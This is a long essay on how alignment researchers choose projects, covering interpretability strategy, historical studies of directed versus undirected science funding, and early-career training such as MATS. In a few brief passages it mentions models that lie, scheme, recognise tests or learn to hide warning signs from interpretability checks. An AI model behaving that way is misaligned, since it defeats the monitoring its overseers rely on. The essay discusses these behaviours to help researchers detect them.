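A researcher who works hard on a proxy may lose sight of what it stands for. A lie detector could score perfectly on examples where the model writes that it is about to lie, yet miss every careful lie. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the new approach, identifies this as the approach's main risk. The team recommends regularly looking for ways that progress on the proxy could fail to advance the North Star, and replacing the proxy when that happens. Redwood's injury classifier shows why this is hard, since the team there recognized how poor its proxy was only after the project.

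The team accepts that the time limit could also make the field miss some of its largest discoveries, which was Ngo's worry about reasoning from impact. Suppose, for illustration, that one direction in ten would succeed after twelve weeks, and half of those show promise within two. A researcher who gives every direction twelve weeks needs 120 weeks per success on average. One who drops everything that shows no promise after two weeks needs only 50, despite abandoning half the good directions. But if the slow successes are worth more than about four times as much as the fast ones, the first researcher produces more value per week.

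The team answers that the limit is a point at which to decide, and that researchers can spend the next two weeks trying another approach to the same hard problem. It also has the impression, from supervising projects, that more people persist too long than give up too soon, but nobody knows the real ratio.

Leo Gao argued for the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a few days after the team's announcement. He says full understanding would be very valuable, though it may turn out to be impossible. Programmers who look for a bug by printing a few values at a time can easily be misled. With a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at each step, they may discover at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Understanding why an alignment method works should also help people predict when it will stop working, which matters if future systems are very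 different from today's.

Gao thinks this work has good feedback of its own. Researchers can remove everything outside the part of a model that supposedly explains a behaviour and see whether the behaviour survives. A 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gao and his colleagues trained new models to be easy to understand, whereas the earlier researchers explained an existing one. Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals.

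This is better than an accuracy score with no clear meaning, but researchers could still improve it for years without learning anything that helps with safety. DeepMind's team would judge ambitious work by what it lets people do. Gao replies, in effect, that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers can make a lot of progress before they have to worry about the measures' flaws.

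One commenter thought that no one could keep all of a model's details in mind, and that anyone who settles for less might as well call the work pragmatic. Another defended the ambitious goal because simpler methods are limited. If developers find a warning sign inside a model and train against it, they encourage the model to hide the sign. Deeper understanding might let them fix the cause. This commenter would call a research direction promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and especially values results in two to five. The commenter and the team could therefore agree about a method's prospects and still disagree about whether to work on it.

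In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), yogesh argued that researchers who take the new approach do the extra work of studying models' internals but have to compete with methods that don't require it. According to yogesh, only work that improves a metric then survives, and people stop asking whether they have understood anything. One of yogesh's examples is a tool in which a language model describes another model's activations in words. The tool's developers warn that it may describe things that aren't there, so it could report that a model was thinking about being tested when it wasn't.

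The danger is real for tools like that, but DeepMind's rules still allow research aimed at understanding. A proxy task can be a prediction that would turn out false if the explanation were wrong. The two researchers who combined a reasoning model with an ordinary one used such a prediction. People who care about a task should also want to know if simpler methods keep outperforming interpretability on it.

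### The revised reasons and what followed

Nanda told Wiblin that he had moved from seeing interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He now agreed with Segerie that it was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. A companion post from Google DeepMind in December 2025 gives a shorter and more modest set of theories of change than his 2022 list. The table shows how some of the reasons changed:

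| 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Inspect a whole model and release it only if it seems safe | Find out whether one harmful act was scheming or confusion |
| Speed up alignment research in general | Help where other methods are weak, such as when models recognise tests |
| Put interpretability tools into training, which Nanda doubted would work | Nudge training toward one of several solutions the model could learn |

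The first change greatly lowers the standard of proof. Showing that a model contains no deception anywhere requires a nearly complete understanding of the model, but investigators can explain a single act by collecting evidence about it, as they did with the shutdown script. The change on training is closer to a compromise, because the team still expects strong training pressure to defeat any such tool, but a gentle push may be enough if the model could easily learn either of two solutions. In one project the team supervised, researchers blocked unwanted concepts inside a model during training, which prevented emergent misalignment.

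In *Intentional Design*, the interpretability company Goodfire says its long-term aim is to predict what a model would learn from each piece of data and then change what it learns. If this works, it will support the people who disagreed with Nanda in 2022.

Arb Research estimated in its 2025 review that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability. AI companies have used some of this work. Anthropic recommended examining a model's internals as a standard part of safety checks before release, and according to hugobowne in *Section 4b*, it did so again for its later model Claude Mythos Preview. But Lindsey's team was already working this way before DeepMind published its rules, so Anthropic's practice is weak evidence of whether the rules help. DeepMind could provide better evidence by publishing how many explorations it stopped after two weeks and returning to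 a few to see what it had missed.

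## What the records of science funding show

A list of one team's abandoned explorations would cover a few dozen cases at most, while older sciences have records of thousands of grants. Since the 1960s, people have searched those records for evidence on whether scientists do more good when someone gives them a target.

Most of this work compares directed research, which aims at a stated use, with undirected research, which aims at knowledge for its own sake. These categories correspond only loosely to backchaining and curiosity, because a funder can set a target without working out the steps to it, and a scientist can do undirected work that somebody else has planned in detail.

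### Tracing weapons and inventions backward

In the 1960s, the US Defense Department wanted to know what its research money had bought. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists examined 20 weapon systems and other major pieces of equipment, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo and a transport aircraft. The teams looked for ideas that an earlier system for the same job hadn't used, and traced each one back to when somebody first thought of it and tested it. They documented 710 of these origins, which they called "events".

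Only 0.3 percent of the events, or about two, came from undirected science. In 61 percent, the people doing the work had a specific system's needs in mind. Directed basic research was used in a weapon after about nine years, while some undirected research took twenty years or more.

The teams didn't look at work done before the end of the Second World War. They also counted only what was new since the earlier system, so they left out any science that both systems relied on. The final report warns against concluding that basic science has little value. It argues that people looking for a smaller amplifier would hardly have invented the transistor without knowing the physics of electrons in solids.

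The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, commissioned a rival study called TRACES. Its researchers traced the history of five civilian inventions, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, as far back as the 1850s. They classified about 70 percent of the events they identified as "non-mission" research, which scientists did to understand something, with no special regard for its use.

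Their figures show how much the time limit matters. Twenty years before an invention appeared, scientists had completed 70 percent of the non-mission events but only 38 percent of the mission-oriented ones. If an invention depended on 70 non-mission events and 30 mission-oriented ones, someone who looked back only twenty years would find 21 of the first kind and about 19 of the second, and the non-mission share would fall from 70 percent to about 53 percent.

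That is still far from 0.3 percent, so the choice of cases and definitions must explain much of the difference. Each study produced evidence for the kind of research its funder already paid for. Hindsight studied improvements to existing kinds of weapon, and such improvements depend heavily on engineering. TRACES studied new inventions and stopped when each one appeared, which left out the later engineering. Its researchers also had wide discretion over what to call non-mission research.

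Another weakness of counting events is that it gives the transistor no more weight than a small improvement to a torpedo. The Hindsight investigators found a less one-sided pattern when they looked at the science that many weapons shared, which included information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of this work was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what was holding design engineers back.

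According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, having a specific application in mind wasn't enough to predict whether anyone would use a result. It seemed to matter more that the scientist knew which engineers needed the knowledge, and that the engineers knew who was working on it. This resembles Hamming's account of scientists who keep important problems in mind while they wait for a way to approach them.

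The investigators also noticed that some important contributions came from scientists whose colleagues doubted their approach. In the sampled cases, the scientist had left the group and found money elsewhere. The investigators concluded that every field needs more than one source of funding.

### What surgeons had to know first

Hindsight's early results impressed Congress, at a time when President Johnson was calling for medical research to "zero in on the targets". Two medical researchers, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, thought scientists had responded badly, with anecdotes. Anyone can pick a story like Röntgen's, who wasn't trying to help heart specialists when he discovered X-rays. *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974) describes how Comroe and Dripps tried to avoid this problem. They asked physicians and surgeons to name the most important advances in heart and lung medicine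 since 1945, and then asked what people had to learn before each one was possible.

Open-heart surgery topped nearly every list. It requires a machine that pumps blood and adds oxygen while the surgeon repairs the heart. John Gibbon started work on one in 1934, the year that pure heparin became available. Heparin stops blood from clotting, and without it even the best pump would have failed. Scientists had discovered it while studying how clotting works. Gibbon also needed safe transfusions, which came from basic research on blood groups, and plastics developed in chemistry laboratories. Comroe and Dripps listed 25 bodies of knowledge that the operation required.

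They used the case to defend undirected research, but Gibbon spent about fifteen years on a single practical goal. He could work backward from the operation because other people, for their own reasons, had already discovered many of the things it required.

In 1976, Comroe and Dripps published an analysis of 529 key articles behind ten advances in heart and lung medicine. They reported that 41 percent of the articles had no clinical aim when written and that 62 percent described basic research. But they counted a study as basic if it looked for the mechanism behind an effect, even if the scientist had a disease in mind. Since 59 percent did have a clinical aim, at least 21 percent must have been both basic and clinically oriented. The figures are therefore better evidence for studying mechanisms than for ignoring practical goals.

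Critics later questioned whether anyone could reproduce these results. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to do so for intensive care of newborn babies. They chose the advances by inviting about 1,750 health workers to vote, but they couldn't find a consistent way to decide which earlier knowledge was essential. For example, doctors had known for some time that giving steroids before a premature birth could help the baby's lungs, but they adopted the treatment widely only after somebody combined the results of several trials. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore arguably essential too. If "essential" is defined loosely, the list of earlier knowledge keeps growing, and if it is defined strictly, every advance seems to follow the same path from the laboratory to animals to patients.

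Grant and colleagues concluded that the original study wasn't repeatable, reliable or valid. They then tried a more mechanical method. They started with recent papers on five advances, collected everything those papers cited, kept the most cited 5 percent, and repeated the process until they had four generations of papers. This took them back about 17 years. At that point, between 2 and 21 percent of the research was basic, depending on the advance. They warn against reading too much into these figures, and the period they covered was even shorter than Hindsight's.

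| Study | Starting point | How far back | Share of undirected or basic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapon systems | 1945 | 0.3 percent of events |
| TRACES | 5 civilian inventions | 1850s | About 70 percent of events |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine | No fixed limit | 62 percent of key articles |
| Grant and colleagues | 5 advances in newborn care | About 17 years | 2–21 percent of papers |

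Someone could defend almost any science budget by choosing one of these figures. All four studies also start with a success and work backward, so they leave out research of either kind that led nowhere.

### Starting from the grants

A fairer comparison starts with everything a funder paid for and traces what came of it. *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) does this for 365,380 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), nearly all that the agency made from 1980 to 2007. The NIH spends more on life-science research than any other funder.

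Li and her co-authors found that about 8 percent of grants led directly to a patent, while 31 percent funded a paper that a private company's patent cited. Counting only the direct patents would have missed most of the effect.

They then compared basic and applied grants in several ways. Company patents cited work from 35 percent of the grants whose summaries mentioned a disease and 30 percent of the others. Grants for research on patients did no better than the rest. Projects that scientists proposed themselves did about as well as those that answered an NIH call on a particular problem, although the NIH-requested projects did slightly better on patents for approved drugs. Even research on simple organisms, which was not aimed at any disease, led to patents almost as often as research on more complex organisms.

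This is the best evidence in the records that a stated practical aim makes little difference to whether research becomes useful, but it has important limits. A patent may cite a paper for legal reasons, and the method misses work that influenced a patent only through other papers. The categories describe the wording of a grant summary or how NIH invited the work, not how the scientist chose the problem. Every grant came from an agency whose purpose is to improve health, so the comparison is weak evidence about curiosity-driven research that no such agency would fund.

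The ranking can also depend on what the funder counts. NIH runs its own laboratories and also pays for research elsewhere. Between 2009 and 2019, scientists elsewhere produced more papers and citations per dollar, while NIH's own scientists produced more work that clinical studies later cited, after adjusting for differences such as topic and track record. NIH's own scientists don't apply for each project; outside experts review their past work, usually every four years. These NIH scientists contributed more to the agency's goal without having to promise results in advance, perhaps because NIH had hired people whose interests already matched its aims.

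### Findings that nobody applied to make

Defenders of undirected research often claim that work on one problem ends up helping with another. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. NIH sorts its grants into more than 200 categories, such as particular diseases, but doesn't sort the resulting papers. The researchers trained a program on the grant summaries and used it to sort the papers, which gave them 1.25 million grant-paper pairs from 90,962 grants.

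In 70 percent of the pairs, the paper belonged to at least one category that the grant didn't. Some categories are nearly the same, such as two for tobacco. After the researchers grouped similar categories, the figure was 58 percent. In 11 percent of the pairs, the paper shared no category with its grant even after the grouping.

A funder can apparently name a target and still get results on other things. Grants that answered a targeted call were slightly more likely than others to yield papers in unexpected categories, though grants for clinical research or a particular disease were somewhat less likely to.

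The 58 percent probably overstates the share of real surprises. If a paper has six categories and the program wrongly adds each one 5 percent of the time, about a quarter of such papers would wrongly appear to contain something unexpected. Many papers also had more than one grant (the 1.25 million pairs involve only about 716,000 papers), so a paper might look unexpected for one grant when another had paid for exactly that work. The program did agree fairly well with two experts who classified 38 pairs by hand. They confirmed 18 of the 19 pairs it had marked as unexpected, and found 4 more among the 19 it hadn't.

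Aslan and colleagues measured how far research moved from its stated subject, not how valuable the results were. A heart research grant that leads to an unimportant paper on diabetes counts the same in their analysis as one that leads to a cure for diabetes.

### Scientists who were allowed to fail

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of changing a chosen gene in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Four years later it was working, and the next set of reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the technique in 2007.

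Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity*, but they wanted evidence from people who hadn't won a Nobel Prize. They studied 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI funds people instead of projects, usually for five years, and generally renews an appointment at least once. The first review is lenient, and the second is much stricter. Scientists who aren't renewed get two more years of money while they look for another funder. By contrast, a typical NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a defined project, and is hard to renew after a failure.

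The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prizes early in their careers and depended mainly on NIH. Some of them were much more likely than others to have been HHMI material, so Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from things like earlier papers and funding. In one version of the analysis, HHMI scientists count once each and everyone else gets this weight:

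weight = p / (1 − p)

Here p is the estimated chance. A prize winner with a 50 percent chance counts as one person, and a winner with a 10 percent chance counts as a ninth of a person.

The HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than similar prize winners, and 96 percent more papers among the most cited 1 percent. They also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. Their research topics changed more too, which suggests that they were taking more risks.

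The cause of this is harder to identify. HHMI scientists had more generous budgets, and their status may have brought them better students and more citations. HHMI might also have recognised promise that doesn't show up in a list of papers. Azoulay and colleagues try to address these explanations, but HHMI didn't assign the appointments at random.

Even if the funding terms were responsible, that isn't evidence against working backward from a goal. Capecchi knew what he wanted to be able to do, and his reviewers objected that it wouldn't work. HHMI's terms let scientists move money quickly out of a failing project, which a researcher with a theory of impact would also want to do. The study mainly supports giving people time and not holding them to their original plan.

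### Asking scientists to promise an impact

For about a decade, until 2020, British research councils required most applicants to describe how their work would benefit society or the economy. Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed academics at a British and an Australian university about such statements. Many described exaggerating or inventing the benefits because they thought it would help them win funding.

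The academics had good reasons to do this, because they were competing with other applicants and a funder could seldom check the promise until years later, if at all. Someone who writes the steps for a project in private has much less to gain from a flattering story, although they may still want to believe in it. Alignment researchers who apply for grants are in the same position as the academics, so a theory of impact in an application deserves less trust than one a researcher wrote before deciding whether to apply. The interviews don't show whether the requirement changed which projects people chose or made the research worse.

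NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried something similar in 2020, when it required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their papers, including possible harms. People who later analysed the statements found that some were much more specific than others. In 2021, the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist. Like the questionnaire from Hendrycks and Mazeika, the statements came too late to affect the choice of project, because authors wrote them after finishing the research.

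### One outcome instead of many

NIH can count almost any medical discovery as a success. If a cancer grant leads to a treatment for arthritis, it has still served the agency's purpose. People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe need particular problems solved, and an unexpected discovery about something else may not help them.

Suppose that 100 directed projects and 100 undirected ones each yield 30 useful results, roughly as in Li's data. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 20 of the directed results bear on the target problem but only 3 of the undirected ones do. A health agency should be indifferent between the two groups, but a funder who cares only about that problem should strongly prefer the directed projects. That preference could reverse if the people setting the target have misunderstood the problem. Ngo and MIRI both think the field still lacks some of the concepts it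 needs. If they are right, the 20 results might bear on the stated target and still do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

A patent or a citation shows that somebody used the research, so a result that these records count as useful can also be harmful. By that standard, training models on human ratings is one of the great successes of alignment research, and even people who think it mainly sped up AI would have to count it as a success.

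In the TRACES cases, scientists had done 85 percent of the non-mission work more than ten years before the invention, compared with 62 percent of the mission-oriented work. If alignment followed the same pattern and dangerous AI were ten years away, it would be late to start either kind of research, especially non-mission research. But those delays date from a time when communication was slower, and they involved products that took years to build. Software results can spread much faster, and other groups reproduced emergent misalignment within months.

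The delays also suggest that some of the undirected research that alignment needs may already have been done. Heparin had already been discovered, but Gibbon still had to find out that it was available and see what it made possible. A researcher who works backward to a missing step could therefore spend a week asking people in other fields whether they have already solved it. UK AISI is trying this on a larger scale by turning the gaps in a safety argument into questions for complexity theorists and economists.

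UK AISI's grants could also provide the records that alignment lacks. It worked on a theory of change with the shortlisted applicants and funded 60 of the 101. In a few years, it could ask reviewers who haven't seen those theories of change what each project contributed, and compare their answers with what the applicants expected.

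## Early projects chosen to build skill

Some advisers suggest judging a first research project mainly by what it teaches. Whichever project a newcomer chooses, it may not reduce AI risk much, since it will probably be small and may soon be out of date. But a skill learned in the first year can improve every later project.

### Four things a first project can build

Career capital means the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later work more effective. For alignment researchers, it has at least four parts:

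- technical skill, such as writing an experiment, finding the bug in it, or proving a theorem
- judgement about problems, often called research taste, which includes knowing what to ask and when to stop
- reputation, which comes from published work and from people who have seen the researcher at work
- access to mentors, who notice mistakes that a beginner can't

An early project can help a newcomer in some ways but not others. Suppose a mentor assigns a newcomer the hypothetical project on test recognition. Writing and running the questions would quickly improve their technical skill, and the mentor could later recommend them to employers. But they would get no practice in choosing a topic.

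A recommendation earned on an early project may help a beginner get hired more than the resulting paper does. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the training programme formerly known as SERI MATS, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they couldn't risk a bad hire. They trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they respected, more than credentials, interviews or publications.

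Better skills improve the work, but a better reputation helps the researcher more than the field, partly because a strong reference can get someone a job over an equally good candidate.

### Scoring a subject by what it teaches

Alongside his 2020 scores for how much each research area helps directly, Critch rated its educational value, meaning how much more effective a researcher who cares about existential safety might become by studying the area or contributing to it. These are some of his scores out of ten:

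| Research area | Direct help | Educational value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 |
| Computational social choice, or how groups combine preferences | 7 | 7 |
| Training several AI agents together | 2 | 6 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 |

Critch gave agent foundations his highest score for educational value because he thinks it does the most to help researchers question faulty assumptions behind safety work. Training several agents together lets researchers see firsthand how hard it is to make a group of AI systems behave well, though he expects companies to use the results mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Human-robot interaction researchers have to think about real people in situations too complex for those people to follow consciously.

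The two ratings are almost unrelated across the ten areas he scored, with a correlation of about 0.1. If he is right, someone who picks a first project for how much it helps directly will learn about as much from it as someone who picks at random.

Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, and he has written papers on agent foundations himself. His measure of educational value mostly covers judgement, which is only one of the four parts of career capital. He guessed that about half of the world's progress in agent foundations came from MIRI, which had only a small team, so a newcomer in 2020 would probably have struggled to find a mentor. What they learned would also do little good until they applied it to other areas, such as interpretability and accountability, as Critch recommends.

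### Leading, contributing and finding a mentor

How much a beginner needs to practise choosing problems depends on the job they want. In *FAQ*, Shah (2021) distinguishes research leads, who come up with research agendas, from research helpers, who mostly carry out projects that leads propose. Leads usually have a PhD in AI or something similar, though some became leads by doing a lot of research without one, and helpers need less research experience. Someone who hopes to lead has to learn to judge problems, while a helper can rely on the lead's theory of impact and concentrate on technical skill.

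Richard Ngo tells people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority. The mentor need not work on alignment, since most of the best ones don't, but a PhD supervisor should at least be keen on alignment-relevant projects because a PhD takes so long. He also thinks that how well someone fits a job in AI safety usually matters more than which job it is. People find their fit by trying concrete projects that give quick feedback. He warns beginners against planning a career of purely conceptual research, because they should assume such work is useless until they turn it into code or proofs.

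Ngo's earlier advice listed scalable oversight, which includes debate, among the three most promising kinds of alignment research, but his later standard for principled work apparently excludes it. A beginner who followed the earlier advice would still have the skills gained from that work, but might need a new reason to use them.

Neel Nanda separates learning from impact in his guidance for beginners in interpretability. He sorts research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. Feedback on writing an experiment comes within minutes or hours, but it may take weeks to learn whether a change of direction was right and many months to learn whether an idea was good. He therefore advises beginners to practise the skills with quick feedback first and to "cheat" when choosing early projects, for example by extending a published paper.

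His plan has three stages. Beginners spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they work in sprints of one or two weeks, review each sprint, and switch projects unless the current one is going very well. In the first two stages, a beginner hardly needs a theory of impact for each project. Perez's warning that juniors do badly without a mentor's direction applies more to the third stage, when a project may last for months.

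### When a year of learning pays off

Time spent learning delays useful work. Suppose a year of pure learning produces nothing but raises a researcher's output by half in every later year. With n working years left, counting this one, the researcher produces n units by starting work immediately and 1.5 × (n − 1) units by learning first. Learning comes out ahead if:

1.5 × (n − 1) > n, which means n > 3

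With three years left, both choices give 3 units. With ten years, learning first gives 13.5 units instead of 10, and with two years it gives 1.5 instead of 2.

A first project may also do some good itself. If g is the rise in later output and d is the direct value of the learning year, as a share of an ordinary year's work, then the number of working years needed to break even is:

(1 + g − d) / g

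| Rise in later output | Learning has no direct value | Learning year is half as useful as an ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11 years | 6 years |
| 50 percent | 3 years | 2 years |
| 100 percent | 2 years | 1.5 years |

Some direct value matters most when a project teaches little. People also learn from ordinary work, so the year of pure learning takes longer to break even. If an ordinary year would have raised later output by 20 percent, the break-even point rises from 3 years to about 4.3.

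Nobody knows how many working years are left before AI makes human research pointless or a catastrophe happens. Suppose two years and ten years are equally likely, and a researcher produces one unit of work a year, or 1.5 units a year after spending a year learning. Starting work immediately then yields 6 units on average, while learning first yields 7.5. So learning first can be the right choice even with an even chance that only two years are left. Work might matter more if only two years are left, because few people will have had time to do any. Starting immediately is better if each unit is worth more than seven times as much in that case as it would be with ten years left.

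The calculation also treats a unit of work as equally valuable in every year, but human work may be worth less each year if AI systems gradually take over research. If its value falls by a third every year and a year of pure learning raises later output by half, the gain never makes up for the work lost during that year, however long the career.

Shorter periods of learning are much easier to justify. A month of learning that raises later output by 10 percent increases total output if more than eleven months remain, counting that month. Nanda's one-month limit therefore makes sense even for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

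### What one training programme asks for and where people go next

MATS places newcomers with experienced mentors for about three months, and its records are some of the best available on early alignment careers. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a programme with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Most mentors limit which projects fellows can choose. One group assigns the direction and lets fellows decide how to pursue it, while others offer a list or agree on a topic in the first two weeks. In the largest group, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects, and fellows get about a week to try some out before ranking them.

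MATS fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through the program, when they already have a project. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that former participants marked these plans out of 100, with 20 points for the threat model, 40 for the theory of change, and 40 for the planned activities and outputs. The median score was 76. So MATS gives most of the marks for reasoning about impact, but participants do much of that reasoning after choosing a project.

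The 63 participants also rated themselves out of ten at the start and end of the programme. On average, their ratings rose by 1.9 points for knowledge of the field, 1.5 for technical skill, 1.4 for research taste and 1.3 for theory of change. The differences are small and the scale is subjective, but the results fit Nanda's view that judgement develops more slowly than technique.

At the start, 69 percent of MATS participants felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82 percent felt confident. MATS had designed the research plan around a funder's application form. This is useful to participants, but someone can get better at presenting a theory of change without getting better at choosing a project.

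Several surveys asked former participants what they did next:

- utilistrutil (2024), in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, reports that 78 percent of 72 respondents from the first four programmes were working on alignment, either in a job or independently.
- Of those who stayed on after one later programme, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety within five months, according to MATS, and 17 percent hadn't found a job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded.
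- A 2025 survey by MATS asked 123 people how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21.

Only 46 percent of the first survey's target group replied. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from about 36 percent, if none of the nonrespondents did, to about 90 percent, if all of them did. In the 2025 survey, skill was the most common single answer, but résumés, connections and references together were mentioned more than twice as often.

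None of this shows what participants would have done without MATS. More than a third of the winter 2023–24 participants said they would have been doing alignment research anyway, mostly without a mentor. In an earlier survey, about a quarter of former participants thought MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month. Because mentors rank their applicants, MATS could run a better test by following people who narrowly missed a place and comparing them with those who narrowly got one. Many applicants narrowly miss a place, since about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer of 2026.

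### Trying several subjects before settling on one

A beginner planning several short projects can stay with one subject or try many. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied what 20,040 scientists, along with artists and film directors, did before their most successful periods. For scientists, a "hot streak" was a run of papers that were cited unusually often in the ten years after publication.

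They measured how widely a scientist's papers were spread across topics with a quantity called entropy:

H = −(sum over topics of p × log p) / log n

Here p is the share of papers on a topic and n is the number of papers. Someone who writes six papers scores 0 if all are on one topic, 1 if each is on a different topic, and about 0.39 if they are split evenly between two topics.

Scientists tended to work on a wider range of topics than usual before a hot streak and a narrower range than usual during it. John Fenn, for example, scored 0.55 for the variety of his topics before his hot streak, when he studied subjects as different as hot surfaces and pairs of molecules. He scored 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on a way of turning large molecules into charged particles that won him a share of a Nobel Prize. Exploration followed by focus coincided with the start of a hot streak 19.2 percent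 more often than the baseline. Either one without the other coincided with the start of a hot streak less often than the baseline.

This supports trying several subjects, but only for people who then choose one. It doesn't prove that exploring causes success. People tend to concentrate on something that has started to go well, so some of the focus may result from the hot streak.

Changing subjects seems to have an immediate drawback. In 2025, Hill and colleagues described a "pivot penalty", in which scientists' work tends to have less impact the further they move from their previous work. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer praised the breadth of the study's data but thought it had looked too little at the benefits of pivoting. The timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer might explain part of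 the result.

The two findings are compatible, because a change of subject can make the next paper worse and a later one better. Beginners have little past work to leave behind, so they probably lose less by exploring than anyone else. An experienced scientist who moves into alignment has more to lose and might start with a problem close to their old field. For instance, a complexity theorist could work on obfuscated arguments in debate before deciding whether to learn to train language models.

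### When practice becomes a habit

Researchers can always say they will work on important problems once they are ready, and the break-even calculation seems to support them. If each year of learning raised later annual output by another 50%, a researcher with ten years left would produce the most by studying for seven years and working for three.

That absurd answer comes from assuming that the tenth course teaches as much as the first. If the gain halves each time, from 50 percent to 25 percent to 12.5 percent, the best plan is two years of learning. A researcher can therefore ask what the next project would teach them that the last one didn't. Nanda's time limits guard against the same excuse, and he warns beginners not to expect to feel finished with the basics. Before starting, a beginner could also write down which skill the project should build and what they will attempt once they have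 it.

People trained on easy problems may also go on choosing them. Projects that give feedback within days teach technical skill quickly, but they also reward beginners for avoiding questions that take longer to answer. This would strengthen the selection Wentworth describes, in which people who get visible results stay in the field. At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, more than 60 percent of participants saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, which gives them a good reason to prefer publishable projects.

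A training programme can also affect what a whole field works on. MATS was training about 60 people when the field had roughly 500 technical researchers, and interpretability featured in 52 percent of that winter's presentations. Rocket and colleagues worried about steering the field by accident, so they planned to give interpretability a smaller share in the next programme.

Nobody seems to have tracked whether researchers keep the habits of their first projects. Some would be worth keeping, such as Nanda's rule of treating every result as false until proven otherwise. A beginner who mostly does quick projects could spend an occasional week on a hard problem, perhaps by trying to break a complete proposal for safe AI, as tsvibt recommends. They probably won't solve anything, but they will learn what it is like to work without quick feedback.

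### If AI systems do the beginner's work

Beginners have traditionally learned by doing simple tasks for more experienced people. The University of Bath's *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* warns that if AI does these tasks better, senior staff may stop delegating them, and nobody will develop the basic skills that more specialised ones depend on.

It is unclear whether AI has reduced early-career employment. According to the news site Forkast's account of a July 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, employment in jobs highly exposed to AI, such as software development, has fallen among 22-to-25-year-olds since the launch of ChatGPT, but has stayed steady or grown among older workers. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* offers another explanation. Across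 four countries, the share of new hires going to early-career workers was 8 to 11 percent lower in 2025 than in 2019. The jobs most exposed to AI were often the ones that had shifted most to remote work, and once the researchers accounted for this, the apparent effect of AI largely disappeared. Their data end in 2025, so they can't show the effects of later AI systems.

MATS Research's interviews with 23 people are closer to alignment, although they record expectations rather than hiring figures. The interviewees thought that within two to five years, organisations would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work. They still wanted people who could run experiments quickly, but expected research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to matter more. Experienced engineers already got more out of AI tools because they could tell when generated code was badly designed,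 whereas juniors often accepted it and built programs that somebody had to rewrite.

AI can also help people learn. Nanda told Wiblin in 2025 that anyone trying to enter a field without using language models was making a mistake, provided they understood the models' strengths and weaknesses. In the break-even example, if AI halved the time needed to learn the skill, learning it would break even after 1.5 years instead of 3. But if AI later did most of the work that required the skill, so that the skill raised output by only 10 percent, the half-year of learning would take 5.5 years to break even.

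Heavy use of AI might also narrow what beginners work on. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a January 2026 study of 41 million papers. Scientists whose papers showed signs of AI use published more than three times as many articles as those who didn't use it, and their careers advanced faster, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Ambitious scientists may have adopted the tools sooner, so the study doesn't show that AI caused their success.

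If the people MATS interviewed are right, beginners should choose projects that require them to make decisions and check results. In the imaginary project, a newcomer could have a model write the two hundred questions, as Perez did for his own tests. They could use the days saved to read a sample by hand, find the questions that measure something other than what was intended, and decide whether the topic is worth another month of work.
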